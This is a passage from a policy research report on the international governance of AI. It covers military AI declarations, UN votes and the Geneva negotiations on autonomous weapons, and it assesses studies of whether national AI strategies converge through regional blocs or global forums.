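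Outsiders can learn very little about whether NATO members comply. The alliance publishes summaries of its strategies but does not appear to publish which systems have passed a review or how each member applies the principles. Allies could refuse to connect their networks to a system they distrust, which would be a serious penalty, but the public might never hear of it.

### Defence texts from regional bodies

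ASEAN's defence ministers adopted a joint statement on AI at a meeting in Penang in February 2025. It encourages cooperation and responsible use, in line with international law, but takes no position on a weapons treaty. The African Union had not finished its common position by April 2026. The Gulf Cooperation Council does not appear to have a common text on military AI, although its members buy a lot of military technology.

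Of these texts, only the EU's attaches conditions to funding. The 2021 regulation on the European Defence Fund, worth about €8 billion over seven years, bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people. It exempts early warning systems and defensive countermeasures. Member states can still pay for weapons the fund excludes from their own budgets.

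### Belén, Port of Spain and Freetown

Regional groups have taken much clearer positions on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. At a conference hosted by Costa Rica in Belén in February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean governments called for the urgent negotiation of a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. That September the Caribbean Community, a bloc of mostly small island states, adopted a declaration in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago. In April 2024 the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) issued a communiqué in Freetown, Sierra Leone, that also called for a binding treaty.

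The Philippines held a similar meeting for the Indo-Pacific in Manila in December 2023, but it ended without a joint communiqué. The participants included countries with large arms industries and close ties to Washington or Beijing, so a common position would have been much harder to reach.

These conferences are a clear case of regional diffusion, but they spread a position that already existed. In Geneva in 2022, about ten governments, including Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, jointly proposed a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Three of these governments later hosted regional conferences.

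### The American declaration and the summits

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. The final version, from November 2023, asks governments to review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses and test systems within well-defined uses. It also asks for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, repeating a provision from the American principles of 2020 and NATO's of 2021. More than 50 states endorsed the declaration, many of them NATO members, but China and Russia did not.

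The first draft also contained a commitment to keep people involved in every decision to use nuclear weapons, and the final version dropped it.

The declaration came out at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, organised by the Netherlands and South Korea. Before the second summit, the organisers gathered support through regional workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago.

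| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 states attending | No | No |

The texts became somewhat more specific as the number of signatures fell. China left first, before the government changed in Washington, so President Trump's policies are not the only cause of the decline.

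### Votes in New York

Every UN member can vote in the General Assembly and in its First Committee, which handles disarmament. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records the first resolution on these weapons, in November 2023. Austria has led the effort, and the Assembly has taken up the issue every year since.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly | United States | Russia |
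|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Against |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against |

In the October 2026 committee vote, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support has been broad and almost flat for four years. The resolutions are not binding, but they can create meetings. The 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that were open to all states for the first time, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). This let the roughly one-third of UN members outside the arms convention in Geneva take part.

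In 2025 the committee also voted separately on 11 paragraphs of the resolution. According to the United Nations roll call, the United States voted for seven and against four, including one on a binding treaty and one on completing the Geneva text "with a view to future negotiations". It therefore objected to less of the resolution than its vote on the whole text suggests. Russia voted for none of the 11, and China abstained on all of them.

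The Netherlands and South Korea had meanwhile taken military AI, the subject of their summits, to the UN General Assembly. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 for a wider resolution that convenes informal exchanges between states in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against it.

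The Assembly also demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI, a commitment Washington had dropped from its declaration. That resolution passed by only 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France opposed it. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) calls the two resolutions pioneering efforts to understand the consequences of military AI.

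### The arms talks in Geneva

A treaty on autonomous weapons would most naturally come from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which already has five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under a Dutch chair drafted a rolling text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Everything in it was provisional until the group agreed on the whole text.

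At the end of 2025, 46 states supported negotiating on this basis. By 4 September 2026, 76 did, 70 of them parties to the convention, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus that day, but *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the report as heavily watered down. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

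The decision fell to a review conference that opened in Geneva on 16 November. Before it met, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

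Løvold describes how the proposal was weakened on the final night. On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", which became a plain protocol and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning the draft still called on them to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

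On 21 November the parties gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left open whether it will be binding and what, if anything, it will prohibit. The group's previous mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). Moving from elements to the instrument itself is some progress, but Russia and the United States can each still veto the result.

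The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that there was no clear mandate to negotiate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favorably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

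Supporters of a treaty can bypass the veto. Under Article 8 of the convention, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree to a written proposal (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The 70 parties that wanted negotiations in September would be enough. But many of them had backed talks within the consensus process, and may be unwilling to go ahead without the main military powers.

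Governments have already negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty outside the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, without the United States, Russia or China. Those treaties changed the behaviour of many other armies. But Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have since left the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia, and the same fear could weaken a treaty on autonomous weapons.

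### Did regional positions become votes?

The 2025 committee votes allow a comparison between states that joined a regional communiqué and similar states that didn't. The table counts all 33 Latin American and Caribbean states as the Belén group, which slightly overstates its membership, and all 15 states that belonged to ECOWAS in April 2024 as the Freetown group. Votes are listed as for–against–abstaining, with the number of non-voting states in brackets.

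| Group | Regional call for a treaty | Whole resolution | Paragraph on future negotiations | Sponsors of the resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean (33) | Belén | 26–0–2 (5) | 25–1–1 (6) | 12 |
| ECOWAS (15) | Freetown | 14–0–0 (1) | 9–0–0 (6) | 2 |
| Other African states (39) | No comparable communiqué | 31–0–1 (7) | 26–0–0 (13) | 0 |
| ASEAN (11) | None | 11–0–0 (0) | 11–0–0 (0) | 1 |
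| Gulf Cooperation Council (6) | None | 5–0–1 (0) | 5–0–1 (0) | 0 |
| NATO (32) | None | 29–1–2 (0) | 27–1–4 (0) | 1 |

The regional communiqués made no visible difference to how states voted. Every African state that voted on future negotiations was in favour, whether or not it had taken part in the Freetown conference. ASEAN members were more united than Latin American states, although ASEAN had never called for a treaty and Latin America had. Support was so high everywhere that a regional position could add little.

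Argentina is the clearest case of a regional position failing to hold. It helped propose the binding protocol in 2022 and voted for the General Assembly's resolution in December 2024 (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024). A year later it voted against the paragraph on negotiations and abstained on the resolution as a whole. By then President Javier Milei had aligned the country closely with the United States, which evidently outweighed the regional position agreed at Belén.

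The Freetown conference may not explain why Mali and Niger changed their votes. They voted against the 2023 resolution in committee, five months before Freetown, and for the 2025 one, but both had announced in January 2024, before the conference, that they were leaving ECOWAS. India, which belongs to none of these groups, also went from voting against in 2023 to abstaining in 2024 and voting in favour in 2025. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania abstained in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and supported the whole text a year later.

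NATO's members share principles on military AI but split when voting on future treaty negotiations. Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Türkiye abstained, and the United States voted against. The first three are on the alliance's eastern flank, and being close to Russia probably influenced their votes more than any NATO text did. Saudi Arabia also abstained, while the other five members of the Gulf Cooperation Council voted in favour.

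The difference is larger for sponsorship than for voting, and sponsorship takes more commitment. Fourteen of the 48 states in the Belén and Freetown groups sponsored the 2025 resolution, compared with none of the other 39 African states. The hosts of the four regional conferences (Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, Sierra Leone and the Philippines) all sponsored it.

This fits the explanation that governments that already supported a treaty hosted the conferences at least as well as it fits the explanation that the conferences won new supporters. Three of the four hosts had already proposed a treaty in 2022. Latin America also has a tradition of disarmament. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, and the region's governments agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out. Most of the sponsors there also have little or no industry that could build autonomous weapons, so they would give up less under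 a ban than South Korea or Türkiye would.

Regional positions seem to matter more in the Geneva talks, where campaigners count a state as a supporter only once it has spoken or joined a statement. In March 2026, 26 countries backed negotiations on the rolling text for the first time. The African Group spoke in favor of a binding instrument at the same session, so its statement may account for much of the increase in supporters. In September the group said the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

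A joint statement is less useful once delegates start to argue over individual words. Russia spoke most often at the March session, according to Automated Decision Research, whose list of the most frequent speakers includes five Latin American countries and no African ones. Brazil, Mexico and Panama were later among the seven governments that wrote the November treaty proposal, but no African or Asian government was.

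## Studies that measure how alike AI policies have become

AI policies are harder to compare than votes on a UN resolution, where every state votes on the same text. Each government writes its own policy, so researchers have to read the documents and decide what counts as a similarity. Several studies have done this for dozens of countries. They find many similarities, but none shows that regional bodies caused them.

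### Degree, direction and scope

Horizontal convergence means that different countries' policies become more alike over time, and vertical convergence means that member states' policies become more like those of their regional body. Faveri and Bhasin apply both ideas to AI and take three measures from older research on policy convergence. Degree is how much the differences between countries shrink, usually measured by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). Direction is whether the average moves towards stricter or laxer rules, and scope is how many jurisdictions the change affects.

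Suppose a bloc has five members, and a researcher scores the strictness of their AI rules from 0 to 10.

| Country | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 |
| E | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 4 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The standard deviation fell by about two thirds, the average rose by one point, and four of the five countries changed their rules. Country E loosened its rules, so convergence left its people with less protection.

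Suppose the bloc published a guide in 2024 that would score 6. The members' average distance from the guide fell from 2.8 points to 1, which is vertical convergence. But if A and B tightened their rules in 2022, the guide could not have caused the change.

Governments can also agree on aims but differ on means, which political scientists call divergence within convergence. For example, two countries may both promise fair AI, but one may pass a law with fines while the other sets up a training course for officials.

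### Seventy-four national strategies

Faveri and Bhasin searched 205 states for a national AI strategy, counting only documents that were strictly about AI and covered the whole country. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published one and 30 more were writing one. The researchers excluded strategies that were unavailable or not in English, and counted updated versions separately. This left 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region.

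The coders read the strategies once to list recurring goals, approaches and principles. They then reread them, gave each strategy a 1 or a 0 for every item, and kept the passage that justified each 1. Spain's 2024 strategy, for example, scored a 1 for supporting research partly because it mentions new university courses and training grants. The paper gives no figure for how well different coders agreed, which matters because they were coding for meaning rather than exact words.

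| Element | Strategies (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 | 96% |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 | 92% |
| Building national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 31% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 20% |

Fewer than 30 strategies encourage public consultation, and fewer than 30 focus on legislation. Nearly every government endorses ethical AI, but most of these strategies include no plan to legislate for it. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt the language of ethics without the commitments. The low figure for national security may be misleading, since many governments cover AI in separate security strategies.

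These counts show that strategies are alike, but not that they have become more alike. Faveri and Bhasin report that convergence accelerated after 2020, but they charted the number of mentions per year, which depends partly on the number of strategies, and that ranged from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019. They acknowledge this problem but argue that percentages would not solve it, because a year with three strategies can easily produce 0% or 100%. They explain the standard deviation measure but do not use it.

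### How closely members match their region

The African Union had the highest vertical convergence. Its members' strategies shared its emphasis on growth, education, research, ethical use and data protection, and only two of their goals were missing from the continental strategy. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little capacity to write AI policy used the continental text as a template.

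EU members matched the European Commission on economic ambition, skills and regulation, but not on human-centred values. The Commission gives more weight to diversity and inclusion, while member states are more likely to name human rights as a goal. In the Nordic-Baltic region the match was mixed, with five shared goals and ten shared approaches. Faveri and Bhasin describe the region's strategy as closer to a declaration of values, and conclude that very abstract regional texts may change little.

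The dates weaken any claim that the regional strategies were the source. Several African Union members had published their own strategies before the continental one, and AlgeriaTech, a news site, describes Rwanda's 2023 policy as one of the de facto references for it. The problem is larger for the EU, because the study's benchmark is a 2025 Commission plan and 69 of the 74 national strategies are older. A 2018 Commission plan could have influenced them, but the study did not compare them with it.

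### Agreement by chance

Even when a bloc's AI strategy came before a member state's, a match between the two is little evidence that the bloc influenced the state if most of the world's strategies contain the same elements. Suppose a bloc's strategy has ten elements, each of which appears in 90% of all national strategies. A member state would share about nine of them even if its officials never read the bloc's strategy, and a state on another continent would share about as many.

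Faveri and Bhasin's counts are close to this. The average strategy in their sample contains 3.5 of the four most common elements in the table above, so a regional text with all four would match almost any country's strategy. The average for the two rarest elements, human rights and national security, is only 0.5, so it would be stronger evidence of regional spread if a bloc's text and most of its members' strategies contained both.

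A researcher can correct for agreement expected by chance by subtracting it from the observed agreement and dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. If members share an average of 9.3 of 10 common elements with their bloc and outsiders share 9, the corrected score is (0.93 − 0.90) ÷ (1 − 0.90), or 0.3. If members share 6 of 10 rare elements and outsiders share 2, the score is (0.6 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 0.5, which is better evidence of influence even though members share fewer elements.

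Faveri and Bhasin could run this test on their existing data by comparing each regional strategy with those of non-members. If Canada's strategy matched the African Union's almost as well as Kenya's did, the high African score would be weak evidence that norms spread through the bloc.

A different way of scoring gives much less support to the idea that blocs shape strategies. *How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers, May 2026) compared 56 national strategies by how much weight each gave to eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth and public services. The strategies fell into four clusters, and EU members appear in all four. France and Germany are grouped with South Korea and Saudi Arabia, Italy and Sweden with the United States, Greece and Estonia with China and India, and Finland and Cyprus with the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia and Singapore, both in ASEAN,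 are also in different clusters.

The two studies probably disagree because yes-or-no coding treats a strategy with one sentence on ethics the same as one with a chapter on it. A country's position in the clusters also depends on which document the researchers choose. Antoine and Chalmers note that the United States' position would change if they used its March 2026 legislative recommendations instead of its 2025 action plan. The scatter is evidence only about strategies, and the AI Act binds France and Finland equally, whatever their strategies emphasise.

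### Countries and regions left out

Faveri and Bhasin write that they excluded 11 strategies not in English, but their country list marks 20 as being in another language. Seven of the 20 belong to EU members and six to Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. The researchers could not obtain the strategies of ten more countries, half of them in Africa. The African Union's result is therefore based on 11 countries at most. Translation would fill some of these gaps, as it did in the Gulf study.

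The regional comparison leaves out ASEAN and the Gulf states because neither had a regional AI strategy, so the study can't show whether guides spread better than strategies.

Latin America's Santiago Declaration is also missing. According to Okolo and Raji, it adopts all ten principles of UNESCO's Recommendation, so even if it were included, a Chilean or Uruguayan strategy that matched it would match the global text just as well.

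Strategies are also a poor guide to law. The list shows Kazakhstan and Vietnam as still working on a strategy, although both have a general AI law in force.

### The Cambridge study of four forums

*Pragmatic pluralism* (2025), by the Cambridge researchers Turobov, Coyle and Harding, compares what international bodies publish rather than what governments do. It analyses 327 documents from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the African Union, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from APEC and 71 from the G20. A large language model did the initial coding, and the researchers checked the quotations and settled the themes by hand. Their map links a theme to a forum only if the forum's documents mention it at least eight times.

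Researchers found that all four forums prioritise the same ten themes: digital transformation, the digital economy, transformative AI, gender equality, policy development, education and skills, international cooperation, work, climate, and AI strategy.

Safety is not among the ten shared themes, and only three of the four forums shared the themes of ethics and cybersecurity. Chance agreement is a problem here too, because "policy development" and "transformative AI" would appear in almost any collection of AI policy documents. The threshold of eight mentions is also low. Work is one of the ten shared priorities but is not among the 15 most frequent themes for ASEAN or the G20. The forums are also not independent of each other, since seven ASEAN members belong to APEC and the African Union has a seat in the G20.

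The sharpest contrast in the study is over data. The African Union and ASEAN favor national control, while APEC and the G20 favor free movement. Turobov and colleagues attribute the split to economic position. Countries with large technology companies gain from collecting data everywhere, while countries without them fear that foreign firms will train systems on their people's data and sell the results back to them.

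This is one of the few findings that separate regional blocs from clubs, but ASEAN's place in it is doubtful. The evidence for including ASEAN includes a statement supporting language models that suit local languages and a complaint about "data poverty" in the Global South. Neither is a call for governments to keep data at home, and ASEAN's digital pact lets willing members agree to allow data flows.

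### Could functional equivalence be proved wrong?

The Cambridge study's central claim is that different rules can serve the same purpose, an idea called functional equivalence. To address bias, APEC favours supervised trials of new systems, ASEAN asks for safeguards when companies deploy a system, the African Union wants to close gaps between social groups, and the G20 wants more varied training data. If these methods all work, diplomats should compare what their rules achieve instead of arguing over the rules' form.

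Very small businesses, many of them informal, employ about 117 million people in ASEAN, more than formal companies do. An AI law that relied on employers' legal departments would miss most of these workers, so a region like this may need different rules to give the same protection.

But the documents show only that the forums mention the same problem. Turobov and colleagues write that ASEAN "mandates" fairness safeguards, although ASEAN's guide is voluntary. They also do not measure whether any company's system became fairer. They call the two opposing positions on data functionally equivalent because each suits the countries that hold it. If opposite rules qualify as equivalent whenever their supporters have good reasons for them, no evidence could count against the claim of equivalence.

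Researchers can test whether two regions' AI rules are equivalent in effect if they choose an outcome to measure and decide in advance how large a difference would refute equivalence. For example, they could send hiring software in both regions thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent ethnicity. Suppose the software in both regions starts out rejecting minority applicants 12 percentage points more often, and the researchers decide that gaps within two points of each other count as equivalent. If the gap falls to four points under one region's rules and to 11 under the other's, the rules are not equivalent for bias in hiring. The researchers would also need to measure a third region without such rules, because the gap might have shrunk everywhere as the software improved.

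### Thirteen international documents

Golpayegani and colleagues looked for common content in 13 texts by the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six of them by hand and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. If each document had drawn its concepts at random from the 75, only about three would have appeared in all six.

Some of that common core was copied, since the G20 took its principles from the OECD. The subject also accounts for some of it, because almost everyone who writes about AI ethics mentions privacy.

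The team also used software to group sentences from all 13 documents by topic. It found 100 topics in the EU's texts and 58 in the others, and 26 topics appeared in both. Eight of the 13 documents came from EU bodies, and none came from ASEAN, the African Union or the Gulf, so the sample is better suited to comparing the EU with clubs and global bodies than to comparing regions.

UNESCO and the Council of Europe shared the EU's emphasis on vulnerable groups, while the OECD, the G20 and the UN resembled one another on many topics. UNESCO, a global body, was thus closer to the two European bodies on vulnerable groups than to the OECD and the G20. The EU's documents shifted from ethical principles before the AI Act to compliance and enforcement after it.

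Golpayegani and colleagues warn that institutions often use the same terms, such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric", for different values. Comparing the wording of policies can therefore overstate agreement. Turobov and colleagues, however, worry that comparing rules understates it.

### Laws and dates

Comparing laws word for word gives stronger evidence of copying than comparing their themes. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an April 2026 conference paper, covers more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Copying between states was rare and mostly involved definitions, although legislators often reused text from earlier bills in their own state. Similarly, the OECD's definition of an AI system has spread much further between countries than any list of duties.

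The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU (2026)) used text comparison to find actual bills containing language from two model bills, one of them from the software company Workday. Researchers could search national laws for the wording of the AI Act or ASEAN's guide in the same way, but translation makes exact matches harder to find.

A country may put its AI rules in several laws, so *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares each country's whole set of measures. For South Korea, this would include the criminal law on sexual deepfakes as well as the AI Basic Act.

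In *Charting the AI Landscape*, Radu (2026) compared the strategies of 25 countries on eight points and found common concerns but different solutions. Only a minority wanted to lead on technical standards, and most deferred to existing international ones. Global bodies may therefore matter more than regional ones for standards, but Radu's comparison was not designed to test that.

Adoption dates are another kind of evidence. Cassar and Meneceur (2025), in *Chronology and global analysis of national artificial intelligence strategies*, give a dated list of strategies since 2016, by country and continent. Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, in *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (2026), used the dates of first strategies in an event study, which compares countries before and after they adopt something at different times. They tested whether governance improved after a country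 published a strategy and found small and uncertain effects. They did not study why governments published strategies when they did.

It is hard to tell whether AI safety norms spread through regional blocs or global forums, partly because AI strategies spread so quickly. *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion* (2023) cites research finding that laws on soil, air and water protection took four to five decades to spread among OECD countries and Central and Eastern Europe. AI strategies reached 95 countries in about nine years, and shocks such as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 affected every government at once. The same paper cites evidence that declarations of a state of emergency during the Covid-19 pandemic clustered by region. But neighbouring countries also tended to face outbreaks at similar times, so regional clustering alone would not show that they copied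 each other.

### A design that could separate the routes

A better study would start with elements that appear in only one possible source. The African Union's four types of AI risk are a good marker of regional influence because UNESCO and the OECD do not use them. UNESCO's rule against social scoring is a good marker of global influence in Southeast Asia because ASEAN's guide contains no bans.

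Researchers would then compare strategies from before and after the regional text appeared, in member states and in similar non-members. Egypt, for example, published strategies in 2021 and 2025, on either side of the African Union's. An invented set of results could look like this, with ten markers of each kind:

| Average number of markers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional markers, members | 1 | 5 | +4 |
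| Regional markers, non-members | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Global markers, members | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Global markers, non-members | 3 | 5 | +2 |

Members gained three more regional markers than non-members, and that difference is the best estimate of the bloc's influence. Global markers rose equally in both groups, so the bloc apparently did not help spread them.

The table cannot show that the global forum spread the norms either, because nearly every state belongs to it. Researchers could test this by comparing countries that UNESCO helped to assess their readiness for AI at different times. If countries' strategies gained UNESCO's markers soon after their assessments, and not before, UNESCO's help would be a likely cause. The most interested governments may have asked for help first, so researchers would also have to check that strategies in early and late countries were changing in similar ways before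 the assessments.

These studies would also need to record who advised each government, the kind of evidence Das and Guha ask for. If the same German agency advised three African governments, a study that left out this advice might credit the African Union with the agency's work.

Adoption dates need a separate analysis. Using data for every country in every year, researchers would test whether a government became more likely to adopt a policy after other members of its bloc had done so, allowing for income, trade with the EU and worldwide events that year. Ninety-five strategies may be enough for this, but too few general AI laws are in force outside the EU. For some years, researchers studying laws will have to rely on comparing drafts, wording and the reasons ministers give.
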